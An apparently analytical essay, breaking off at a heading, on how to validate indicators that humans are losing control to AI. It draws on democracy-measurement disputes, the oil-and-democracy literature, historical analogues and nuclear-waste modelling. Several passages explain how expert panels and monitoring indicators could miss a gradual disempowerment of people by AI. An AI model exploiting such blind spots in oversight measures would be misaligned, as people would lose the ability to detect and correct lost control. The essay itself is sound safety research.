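By 2024 many political scientists believed that democracy was declining worldwide, and average scores from V-Dem and the campaign group Freedom House had fallen modestly over the previous decade. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found hardly any sign of this decline in records that require little judgement. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

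Little and Meng rescaled 12 such measures from 0 to 1 and averaged them. After 2000, this index generally kept rising slowly while the expert-based scores declined slightly.

The experts' standards may have changed more than the countries did. News about backsliding could make every expert stricter, so a fall in the average score could reflect a real decline in democracy, stricter scoring, or both. V-Dem's model adjusts for an expert who is always strict, but it can't detect when all experts become stricter in the same year.

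Leaders might instead have switched to subtler methods that experts notice and election records miss. Little and Meng reply that leaders who had become better at undermining democracy should be winning more elections. This is reasonable, but they concede that leaders may have governed worse and cheated more, so that the cheating only made up for the votes they would have lost. Little and Meng argue that the evidence for a decline is too weak, not that the decline is imaginary. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they stress that everyone in the debate agrees some countries are backsliding.

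Ten researchers connected with V-Dem, including Knutsen and Marquardt, answered them in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They object first to the index, which weights all measures equally, so having no term limits lowers a country's score as much as denying everyone the vote. Its measure of competition for the legislature has seven levels, and the lowest five all describe countries where the opposition holds no seats, so a competitive democracy could deteriorate a long way before its score changed. In 43% of cases, at least a quarter of the measures were missing. Compiling the underlying records also takes judgement. When two people coded the same elections for one of the datasets, they agreed 83% of the time on average.

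Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic. If all of them had, scores should have fallen almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined clearly, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Experts can also revise their old ratings, so those who had become harsher might have lowered their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% changed any past score from 2019 onwards, and the changes did not tend towards pessimism.

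The revisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because rereading old answers takes effort and an expert who had slowly become stricter might never think to do it. The uneven pattern across countries is more persuasive, though pessimism could also produce it if experts were pessimistic mainly about countries in the news. Knutsen and colleagues admit that the model probably couldn't correct for the change if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

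*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how experts rate single countries. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered the question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered it afterwards. If pessimism about the world affects country ratings, the first group should have given lower ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no change, the first group rated their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.02).

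The researchers also asked about something irrelevant, the quality of the country's restaurants. Experts who had first thought about world democracy rated the trend in restaurants at 0.63 instead of 0.71, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general pessimism out of judgments about their own subject. That may be right, but the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. A single survey question is also a very weak prompt for pessimism compared with ten years of reading about democratic decline. The experiment makes a large, easily triggered bias less likely, but it doesn't rule out one that develops slowly and is shared by all experts.

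In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of evidence by using observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices. The predicted scores show backsliding, but it starts later and is milder than in some of the original indices. This result partly supports Little and Meng, and it is more convincing because two of the four researchers had also signed the V-Dem team's reply.

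Undisputed ratings can support opposite conclusions, depending on how analysts combine them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* contrasts unweighted democracy averages, which look fairly stable over recent decades, with a V-Dem score that weights each country by the size of its economy. The weighted score has fallen steadily since 1999, mainly because undemocratic countries such as China have grown richer, and it could fall even if no country became less democratic. A panel rating human control would have to choose between counting sectors equally and weighting them by people, money or decisions, and that choice could determine whether control appeared to be declining.

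Scholars of democracy can at least compare the ratings with election results and dated breakdowns of democracy. For control over AI, the nearest equivalents of election results are override rates and similar statistics, which are the indicators the panel is supposed to test. If the panel and the statistics disagreed, researchers would have no third record to show which was wrong.

### A proposed index of power over AI

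*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes the closest equivalent to V-Dem for AI, though it is still a plan. The index would track how AI changes the balance of power between technology companies, governments, universities and civil society (the public and the organisations that represent it).

They treat power as a relation between two parties, so they would describe each group's power over each other group separately, along six dimensions. For a technology company's power over a government, these might be:

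| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Bases: the resources it can draw on | Money, data and computers |
| Means: how it uses them | Lobbying and expert advice |
| Scope: what it can influence | The wording of an AI law |
| Degree: how much it changes the odds | A weak law becomes 30 percentage points more likely |
| Cost of exerting the influence | What the company spends on lobbying |
| Cost of going along with it | Votes the government loses |

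Four groups have 12 such relations, so even the simplest version would have 72 entries. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be comparable and that no single number could describe a group's total power. They would publish a profile of each group, the figures for each pair and a written report. They have not yet calculated any values.

To settle the details, they recommend the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, repeating this until the answers stop changing. Anonymity matters because the panel would include people from all four groups, and a campaigner might otherwise defer to a famous professor or a company's chief scientist.

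The index could help show whether a few companies were gaining power over everybody else. It would be a poor measure of people losing control to AI, because Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors. If a ministry and its supplier both came to depend on models that neither understood, each could lose influence over the results while the balance between them stayed the same. The researchers could add AI systems as a fifth party, which would raise the number of relations from 12 to 20. They would then have to decide what an AI system wants, because under their definition a powerful party gets others to act in line with its wishes.

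Delphi rounds also make experts' answers less independent. Experts who read a summary of everyone's answers may correct their own mistakes, but they may also adopt someone else's. Stable agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among experts who never saw each other's answers.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Separate judgements are valuable because researchers can sometimes calculate how often two imperfect tests are wrong without learning the truth about any single case. They use latent class analysis to infer the hidden true state from the pattern of agreement between the tests. Hui and Walter published a well-known version for medical tests in 1980.

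A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly rules out. When researchers apply two tests in two populations, there are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of true cases, or prevalence, in each population. Every case gets one of four combinations of results. The shares of these combinations must add up to 1 within a population, so each population provides three independent equations, for a total of six.

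One of these equations gives the share of cases in which both tests are positive. If *π* is the prevalence, *Se* stands for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, then

P(both positive) = *π* × *Se*<sub>1</sub> × *Se*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *Sp*<sub>2</sub>).

The first part covers true cases that both tests detect, and the rest covers false alarms that both raise. In an invented example, a panel reads the files of 2,000 firms and a separate team runs a reversal exercise at each.

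| Panel's verdict | Result of the exercise | 1,000 heavily automated firms | 1,000 lightly automated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lost | Control lost | 290 | 74 |
| Control lost | Control kept | 160 | 96 |
| Control kept | Control lost | 160 | 176 |
| Control kept | Control kept | 390 | 654 |

The six equations give, from these counts alone, a prevalence of 50% among the heavily automated firms and 10% among the others. Sensitivity is 80% for the panel and 70% for the exercise, and specificity is 90% for the panel and 80% for the exercise. A second solution, with "lost" and "kept" swapped, fits equally well, but researchers can discard it because it would make both tests worse than guessing.

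The two prevalences must differ, because otherwise the second population only repeats the equations from the first. Each test must also be equally accurate in both populations, which is doubtful here, since lost control may be harder to recognise in a heavily automated firm. Above all, the tests' errors must be independent. Among firms that have lost control, the panel must be no more likely to miss a firm that the exercise missed than one it caught, so that the equation can multiply the two sensitivities.

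Researchers need all six equations to solve for the six unknowns, so they have none left to check these assumptions. A third test would add equations, but allowing its errors to depend on those of the other two would add unknowns. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy.

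### When every expert makes the same mistake

Experts on lost control would probably read the same reports and look for the same signs. Suppose people actually lose control in 20 of 100 sector-years, each of which is one sector in one year. Every expert looks for a publicised case in which staff tried to overrule an AI system and failed. Such cases appear in ten of the 20 losses and nowhere else. In the other ten losses, nobody tried to overrule the system because the people who could have done so had already left.

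The experts agree on all 100 cases, yet each has a sensitivity of only 50%. Because the two experts never disagree, latent class analysis would estimate their sensitivity and specificity at 100% and the number of losses at only ten. In V-Dem's model, the agreement would similarly count as evidence that the experts were reliable.

Suppose researchers use this panel to test two indicators. One flags exactly the 20 true losses, and the other flags every case that shows the sign the experts look for.

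| | Flags the 20 true losses | Copies the experts' sign |
|---|---|---|
| Losses detected, according to the panel | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms, according to the panel | 10 | 0 |
| Losses detected in reality | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms in reality | 0 | 0 |

Half of the perfect indicator's alarms appear to be false, while the indicator that misses half the losses gets a perfect score. Researchers who chose between them on this evidence would discard the only one that detects the hidden losses.

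Adding experts does not help if they all rely on the same sign. If five experts each missed half of the 20 losses independently, all five would miss a given loss only about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>), so together they would notice about 19 on average. Experts who all miss the same ten losses would notice only the other ten, regardless of how many experts there are.

Experts with different sources would help more. Some could interview former staff, while others could watch reversal tests or study the sector from abroad. People with their own sources exposed the errors in Horizon. Researchers could also write vignettes in which the usual sign is absent but an attempt to take back control has failed. If every expert rated these as safe, they would clearly share a blind spot. Like planting errors to test human reviewers, this works only for blind spots that somebody has thought of.

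### Experts who have seen the indicator

If panel members know an indicator's results, their judgments can make the indicator, even a useless one, look more accurate than it is. This can happen even when the panel uses varied sources. Medical statisticians call it incorporation bias, because the result being tested becomes part of the standard used to test it.

For example, an indicator might flag 50 of the 100 sector-years at random, including 10 of the 20 true losses, so that its sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. The panel judges 60 cases correctly from other evidence, 12 of them losses. In the other 40 cases, eight of them losses, the members are unsure and follow the indicator, which flags 20. The panel therefore declares 32 losses. The indicator flagged 26 of these, an apparent sensitivity of 81%, and did not flag 44 of the other 68 cases, an apparent specificity of 65%. Both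 figures exceed 50% only because the panel copied the indicator in the 40 unsure cases.

Adjudication committees avoid this by withholding the result under test. That is easy with one patient's blood test but hard with a published national statistic, because anyone qualified to judge the country has probably seen it. Researchers could collect verdicts before they publish the indicator. They could also include the indicator in the files given to a random half of the panel, then compare the two halves' verdicts, much as Marquardt and colleagues varied the order of their questions. But if the experts had learned from years of earlier figures what lost control was supposed to look like, withholding the latest figure would not make their judgement independent.

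### Forecasts that nobody can score

Experts can also estimate how likely a permanent loss of control is. Forecasters normally have a reason to be careful because somebody will eventually check their forecasts against what happened, but a question about permanent loss may never get an answer.

In 2021 Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes can't be observed. The organisers split skilled forecasters into groups and score each person on how closely they predict the median forecast of another group. People in different groups can't coordinate, so each has to guess what other careful people will conclude, and often the best way to do that is to analyse the question carefully. On questions whose answers the researchers could check, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

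The method rewards forecasts based on shared knowledge, so it penalises a forecaster who knows more than the others if she reports her own estimate. Suppose she has found the hidden losses and puts the risk for a sector at 20%, but expects the other group, which relies on the visible sign, to forecast 5%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the other group's median, she expects a penalty of 0.15<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0225, for reporting 20% and none for reporting 5%. The organisers could let her explain her evidence to the other group before anyone forecasts. Her honest forecast would then score best if she persuaded them, but otherwise she would still score best by matching a forecast she believed was wrong.

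## Partial historical analogues

People have lost influence over their governments many times, and later observers have often established what happened. A historical analogue is a past case that has a known outcome and shares part of the mechanism by which humans might lose control to AI. If an indicator gave warning in enough of these cases, researchers would have some reason to trust it for AI.

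In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues use as their main example the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from outside, usually by selling oil, and depends less on taxing its citizens. They argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite. They expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits to become less responsive in the same way. Political scientists can test the part of this argument about oil, because many countries have had oil for decades and researchers outside those countries have rated how democratic they were.

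### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used 2,183 yearly observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The outcome was a democracy rating from 0 (perfect autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and the main indicator was fuel exports as a percentage of national income. His model predicts a country's rating from its fuel exports five years earlier. It also adjusts for mineral exports, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the year, and the country's rating five years earlier. Because it includes the earlier rating, the model mostly measures how democracy changed over the five years.

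Each extra percentage point of national income from fuel exports was associated with a democracy rating 0.035 points lower (standard error 0.005). In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45% of national income, which corresponds to a rating roughly 1.5 points lower. Mineral exports had a similar association with autocracy, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers.

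Ross then tested whether taxes explained the result by adding to his model the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a democracy rating 0.2 points higher, and including the tax share reduced oil's estimated effect by 17%. Statisticians use the same calculation, called the "proportion explained", to assess surrogates in medicine. On this estimate, the tax share would capture only about a sixth of oil's effect on democracy. The rest might come from spending on patronage or the security forces, for which he found weaker signs, or from unmeasured factors.

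The tax share would also give little warning. It predicted democracy a year later, but the association was smaller and not statistically significant when he used a lag of two or three years. He also cites Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found little evidence that taxes there had led people to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not gone on to press for democracy.

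A more basic reason for doubt is that Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Denmark could make oil seem responsible for differences that had other causes. One remedy, which statisticians call fixed effects, is to compare each country only with itself in other years. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The method may have missed a real effect, because many countries' reliance on oil changed little over 27 years, which leaves few useful comparisons.

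### Two centuries of oil data

In 2011 Haber and Menaldo applied fixed effects to data from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that oil kept countries from becoming democratic. They also examined 53 states that relied on oil or other resources, and concluded that 45 had benefited or been unaffected and eight might have been harmed.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that all 53 states had the resource, so the sample had no states without it for comparison. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without much oil moved further in that direction. Similarly, more than nine in ten patients on the two dangerous heart drugs survived, but the survival rate was higher in the placebo group.

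Their other objection is that most of Haber and Menaldo's 207 years come from before the 1970s, when a theory about governments that live on oil money had few cases to apply to. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person a year (in 2007 dollars). By 2006 there were 49. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry, most often between 1973 and 1976, or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

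Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries above the $100 threshold became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as others. From 1980 to 2002, the others became democratic more than twice as often, and five times as often when the threshold was $500. The later result held with fixed effects, with different measures of resource wealth, and with any break between 1982 and 1990. They are less sure about the earlier period. In the published abstract of *The big oil change*, they write only that Haber and Menaldo "might be correct" about the years before the 1970s.

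Their explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both sets of results, and because oil should free a government from depending on its citizens only once the government receives the money. But other things also changed around 1980. Many of the countries that became democratic soon afterwards were in eastern Europe, where Soviet control ended and few countries had much oil. The models control for changes that affected the whole world in a given year, but not for changes concentrated in one region. In a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross says that most published studies fit the idea that resources do harm, but that researchers disagree considerably about how and under what conditions, and a handful think the harm is illusory.

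### Lessons for a measure of dependence

An analyst in 1975 who tested whether oil production gave early warning of unaccountable government would have found almost no difference between oil producers and other countries in 35 years of data. She might reasonably have dropped the indicator just before it began to matter. It began to matter because the oil money was going to different people. A measure of how much work AI does could be misleading in the same way, since its meaning would depend on whether the profits went to workers, shareholders or the state.

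The tax measure has a related weakness. It counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages and sales. If a government drew 80% of its revenue from people's wages and purchases, and twenty years later drew 80% from the profits of AI companies, its score would be 80 in both years, even though this is exactly the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Anyone adapting the measure to AI would have to separate taxes that depend on people's work from taxes that don't, which would be difficult for a company that uses both people and AI.

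The oil studies also explain a different outcome. Andersen and Ross ask whether oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns people who have influence and lose it. An indicator that predicts which dictators will survive might not predict democratic decline. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and was still one in 1995, when fuel exports were 13% of its national income.

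A society can depend on people's work without giving them any influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no vote and could not leave. The Gulf states now depend heavily on migrant workers, who can't vote and can be deported. A measure of dependence on human labour would be high in both cases, so to indicate influence it would also have to record whether workers could safely withhold their labour.

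Gulf citizens are in almost the opposite position. Private employers there rely relatively little on their work, and the state has often needed little tax revenue from them, but many live well on public jobs and benefits. This looks like relative disempowerment, in which people prosper without having much influence. But their rulers still need officials and soldiers, and have reason to fear unrest.

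The form of unrest may also change. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that autocrats with oil often struggle with violent challenges but seem to suppress other kinds of political pressure easily. Someone who tracked only strikes and demonstrations in these countries, as Jedlička's argument about resistance to AI might suggest, could mistake a change in the kind of opposition for a decline in it.

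### Lost territory and reversed coups

Two other kinds of case involve larger losses of influence than those in the oil studies. In one kind, the loss lasted for generations, and in the other, people reversed it. The table compares both with the oil states.

| Case | Possible early indicator | Outcome | Who recorded it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich states since the 1970s | Oil income per person, or the share of revenue from taxes | Whether the country became more democratic | Researchers, mostly outside the country | A state that needs no workers, soldiers or officials |
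| Indigenous peoples in North America | How much traders and colonial governments needed them | Loss of land and self-government | Mainly the governments and companies that gained, along with Indigenous oral histories | A similar people spared epidemics and mass settlement |
| India (1975–77) and Uruguay (1973–85) | Governments bypassing courts and parliaments | Loss of democracy, then its return | Journalists, exiles and later inquiries | Equally good records from countries that never recovered |

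Earlier Indigenous history bears more directly on the mechanism than the modern contrast that Kulveit and colleagues draw between thriving Indigenous cultures and their marginal position. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, French and British traders and officials around the Great Lakes needed Indigenous people as trappers, guides and military allies. The historian Richard White argued in 1991 that each side had to bargain because neither could get what it wanted by force. After the War of 1812, the United States had much less reason to fear an alliance between Britain and Indigenous nations, and settlers wanted land more than furs. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 and stopped making treaties with Indigenous nations in 1871.

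A measure of how much the newcomers needed Indigenous people would have fallen before many of these losses, which supports the disempowerment argument. But during the same period, epidemics killed a large share of the Indigenous population and millions of settlers arrived. Both would have reduced Indigenous peoples' power even if the fur trade had continued to flourish, so we can't tell from this case how much of the loss happened because the newcomers no longer needed them.

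The case also does not show that a thriving culture hid the loss while it was happening. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast central to many Pacific coast peoples, from 1885 to 1951. The digital media and wider audiences that Kulveit and colleagues describe came much later, when some peoples were regaining authority. In 1975, for instance, an American law allowed tribes to take over federal programmes that served them. In these examples, culture and political influence were suppressed together and recovered partly together, so a count of ceremonies or artworks might have been a better warning than the modern contrast between culture and influence suggests.

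In India and Uruguay, an early indicator could have correctly predicted the loss of democratic control but missed its later recovery. In 1973 Indira Gandhi's government passed over three senior judges to appoint a chief justice it preferred. In June 1975 it declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. But in March 1977 Gandhi held an election, lost it and left office. In Uruguay, presidents relied heavily on emergency powers from 1968, and a coup followed in 1973. A general strike against the coup failed after about two weeks. In 1980 about 57% of voters rejected a new constitution proposed by the military, and a civilian president took office in 1985.

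In 1976 an observer would have recorded a loss of democracy in both countries, and experts who rate democracy year by year still record one for that year. The observer could have predicted these losses from the earlier attacks on courts and parliaments, but not how long they would last (21 months in one country and nearly 12 years in the other) or that either would end. People recovered power partly because the rulers still relied on others to run the country and count the votes. Kulveit and colleagues add that past regimes tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

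### Reweighting the past

Researchers who want to apply a result from one setting to another call the problem transport. The simplest method divides past cases into categories, estimates the effect in each, and then weights these effects by how common each category is in the new setting. If *z* stands for a category,

effect in the new setting = Σ<sub>z</sub> (past effect in *z*) × (share of the new setting in *z*).

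The changes in democracy in the table come from Ross's model, which predicts what happens over five years when a country of 20 million people with no oil starts exporting $10 billion worth of oil a year. The shares of countries are invented.

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy rating | Share of past countries | Share of new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 | 50% | 20% |
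| $1,720 | −0.54 | 30% | 30% |
| $8,000 | −0.16 | 20% | 50% |

The average effect of oil is −0.66 in the past countries and −0.43 in the new ones. At any given level of income, oil does the same damage in both groups, but more of the new countries are rich enough for the damage to be small.

The calculation is right only if the effect within each category stays the same, and the oil dispute shows how it can change. A country could have had the same income and oil in 1965 and 1985, but by 1985 its government was receiving the profits. Researchers could add a category for who received the profits once they knew that it mattered, but few would have thought to do so in 1965.

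The formula requires every category in the new setting to have occurred in the past. Suppose that four in ten of the new countries could run their economies, offices and armies without human labour. No past country could do this, so there is no past estimate of the effect to put into the formula. The other six in ten would contribute 0.6 × −0.43, or about −0.26, to the average effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unknown effect could in principle be anywhere from −10 to 10, so the average could be anywhere from −4.3 to 3.7. Thousands more observations of oil states would barely narrow this range.

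An analyst could instead assume that the pattern in past cases continues. Suppose people's influence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 80 where a state depended on people for all of its work, 70 where it depended on them for 90%, and 60 where it depended on them for 80%. A straight line through these points reaches zero influence at 20% and minus 20 when the state needs nobody. Influence can't be negative, so the line must bend somewhere. The three points are consistent both with influence leveling off at 50 because courts and elections still worked and with it dropping suddenly when the last soldiers became unnecessary.

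Kulveit and colleagues accept that history has no such case. They say the influence people get from being needed is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". This makes their argument difficult to refute with past recoveries or support with past declines. The analogues are more useful for an earlier stage. A government funded by AI profits that still employed human police and officials would resemble an oil state in the ways that matter most to the theory, so researchers could at least start with the evidence from oil states to predict its behavior.

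### Cases chosen because their endings are known

Researchers usually find analogues by starting with a memorable outcome and working backwards, which can make almost anything look like a warning. Suppose that 20 of 100 states lost democracy and that government debt had risen beforehand in 18 of them. A historian who studied only those 20 would report that rising debt preceded 90% of the losses. But if debt had also risen in 72 of the 80 states that stayed democratic, the rate would be 90% in both groups, and rising debt would not have helped predict which states lost democracy.

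Ross raises the same problem with earlier work on oil. Most of these studies each covered a single oil-rich country in the Middle East, where virtually every government had been authoritarian since independence. Because the outcome varied so little, specialists could not separate the effect of oil from the effects of religion, colonial history or culture, so Ross included countries from the rest of the world.

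Reversed breakdowns may also be easier to study than lasting ones, because a regime that stays in power can keep its police files closed. After Gandhi lost the election, the new government set up a commission to investigate abuses during the emergency. The best evidence may therefore come from countries that recovered. Similarly, the heart recordings that made lorcainide look effective came only from patients who lived long enough to be recorded.

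The choice of examples can introduce bias even when each example is accurate. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where they say the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. A sceptic could cite Singapore, which also needed educated workers but has had the same governing party since 1959. Ross himself names Malaysia, Chile and Botswana as countries that have done relatively well despite their oil or minerals.

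In a fairer test, researchers would set the rule for choosing cases before looking at how the cases ended. For example, they could include every state since 1900 in which the share of revenue from taxing people fell by a third within twenty years. They could then fit the indicator to one period and test it on another, as medical statisticians hide one trial and predict its result from the rest. An oil indicator fitted to the years from 1940 to 1980 would have failed this test badly after 1980. That failure would matter for judging an AI indicator, because the move to an AI economy would be a larger change than the nationalisation of oil.

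### Somebody always gained

In each of these analogues, some people gained the power that others lost. Oil money strengthened rulers, settlers and their governments took Indigenous land, and generals took over from elected politicians in Uruguay. Gradual disempowerment might eventually have no human winners, which affects the indicators researchers can test on historical cases.

An indicator of concentrated power could have an excellent record in every historical case and still fail to detect a loss of human influence to AI systems. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of influence. If a coup leaves one of them with 55 and the other nine with 5 each, the total is still 100, but any measure of inequality would rise sharply. If AI systems instead come to make most of the decisions and each person is left with 1 unit, people have lost 90% of their influence, but the inequality among them is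 still zero.

The early stages might look more like the past, since the owners of AI companies or the officials who direct AI systems could gain influence while most people lost it. A measure of inequality in influence would then rise. If those owners and officials later came to depend on systems they could no longer direct, the measure would fall, and anyone relying on the historical record would mistake this for a recovery.

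## Models and other fields whose outcomes lie beyond observation

No past society ran without human labour, so researchers can't study the case that matters most to the disempowerment argument in history, but they can include such a society in a computer model. Climate scientists and engineers who plan nuclear waste repositories have relied on models for decades, because they also have to advise governments before anyone can observe the final outcome.

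### Waste buried for a million years

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The rules for Yucca Mountain, a repository site in Nevada that the US government studied for decades but never opened, set radiation limits for a million years. A licence therefore depends on models of how water might carry radioactive material through the rock to people. American and Swedish regulators acknowledge in *Model validation from a regulatory perspective* that nobody can compare such predictions with a repository's performance over the times and distances that matter. They at least know what they would measure, because radiation dose has an agreed definition.

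Groundwater models combine the conservation of mass with Darcy's law, *q* = *K* × *i*. Here *q* is the flow of water through each square metre of rock, *K* is how easily water passes through the rock, and *i* is the slope that drives the flow. Modellers can't measure *K* everywhere, so they calibrate the model by adjusting *K* until the model reproduces the water levels in their boreholes.

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, object that calibration doesn't give a unique answer. Suppose groundwater drains steadily towards a river. Rain soaking into the ground raises the water levels, and permeable rock lowers them. If ten times as much rain soaks in and the rock is ten times as permeable, the levels are the same but the water moves ten times as fast. One model might predict that water takes 50,000 years to get from the waste to the river, and another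 5,000, though both match the water level in every borehole. To choose between them, modellers would need another kind of evidence, such as the age of the groundwater.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that modellers cannot prove a model of a natural system true. People can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where they know all the components. Natural systems are open. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, and they apply measurements from small samples to blocks of rock metres or kilometres wide. If a prediction fails, they may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out.

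A successful prediction doesn't prove a model. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding her there doesn't show that it is raining. But Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model, though never completely. Successful predictions make it more probable, especially if the tests are numerous and varied. They expect the same limits to apply to many economic models, and they think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and challenging existing ideas.

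They also cite a review of five post-audits, in which researchers return years later to check a model's predictions. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a later change, and several had calibrated their models on records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. The sample is small, but these models failed even though they were predicting years ahead rather than millennia.

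### Fit for a stated use

De Marsily and colleagues had already replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992, in a paper that Andréassian (2023) discusses in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. They argued that nobody seriously doubts the conservation of mass, and that Darcy's law has worked in a huge number of cases. In their view, the uncertain parts are the properties and geometry of the rock, which modellers can test against data they did not use for calibration. Passing such tests would give modellers more confidence, though not certainty. Konikow and Bredehoeft answered that the word "valid" misleads the public, but they agreed that checking old predictions was useful.

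Much of this dispute is about what "validated" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, counts a model as validated if it meets a stated standard of performance for a stated use, even if the theory behind it remains provisional. Validating a surrogate in medicine means something close to this. Rykiel adds that a model needs to be validated again if its context changes. The context of a nuclear waste repository will change a great deal in 100,000 years.

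In 1986 the hydrologist Klemeš proposed a series of progressively harder tests for models. Modellers first calibrate a model on one period and test it on another. They then test it on a neighbouring river basin, then on a period with a different climate, and finally on a neighbouring basin in a different climate. Researchers could similarly calibrate a model of delegation on one country's banks while AI spread slowly and test it on another country's banks while AI spread fast. They could not test it on a society that no longer needed human work.

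Even a small extrapolation can produce large errors. *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2* (Finsterle, 2026) reviews a blind test for SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste. Four teams received laser scans of the surfaces of one fracture in a 20 by 20 by 25 centimetre block of rock. They had to predict how much water would flow through the fracture under pressures of up to 40 megapascals, about 400 times atmospheric pressure. The organisers withheld the measured flows until the teams had finished. Most models overestimated the flow by a factor of ten or more, though most correctly predicted how it would decline as the pressure rose.

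Several teams then adjusted their models to fit the measurements. Finsterle points out that those measurements could no longer be used to test the revised models, which therefore needed new data. The teams also hadn't stated in advance how large an error they would accept. Their conclusions ranged from successful validation to fundamental failure, with no agreed standard for deciding who was right.

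### Natural reactors and safety cases

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories wrote in *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* (1991) that repository models "can never be validated", and that validation therefore consists of building confidence. Oreskes and colleagues called a version of this statement almost incomprehensible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that a model's intended use should determine how much validation it needs.

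One source of confidence is the natural analogue, a place where something similar has already happened over a very long time. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal. They worked out that about two billion years ago the ore had formed natural nuclear reactors that ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactors produced plutonium and many of the same waste products as a power station. Most of the uranium and plutonium stayed within a few metres, while much of the iodine, caesium and krypton escaped.

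No laboratory could run an experiment for two billion years. But Oklo had no metal canisters, and its rock and chemistry differ from those of a planned repository. Geologists could also find it only because the ore was still there. If water had dispersed nine similar deposits, nobody would know about them, so Oklo shows that such material can stay in place for that long, but not how often it does.

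Other analogues each provide evidence about only one part of a repository. Sweden plans to seal its waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them about 500 metres down in crystalline rock. To learn how slowly copper corrodes in clay, researchers studied a bronze cannon from the *Kronan*, a warship that sank in the Baltic in 1676.

In a safety case, the company that wants to build a repository sets out its measurements, experiments, analogues and models, and explains why together they support the claim that the repository will be safe. It also calculates the radiation dose that would result if a canister or the clay failed. Regulators and other reviewers then look for weaknesses. In 2018 Sweden's radiation safety authority recommended approving the plan, while an environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper would last. The government approved the plan in 2022.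 No one had validated the prediction that the repository would be safe, but the dispute was about a specific weakness that researchers could investigate.

Several barriers add much less safety if one event can defeat them all. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake that breaks all three raises the total to about one in a thousand. A safety case for human control might list trained staff, courts and rival suppliers as barriers, but all three could fail together if they depended on the same AI.

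### Using today's climate to judge a forecast

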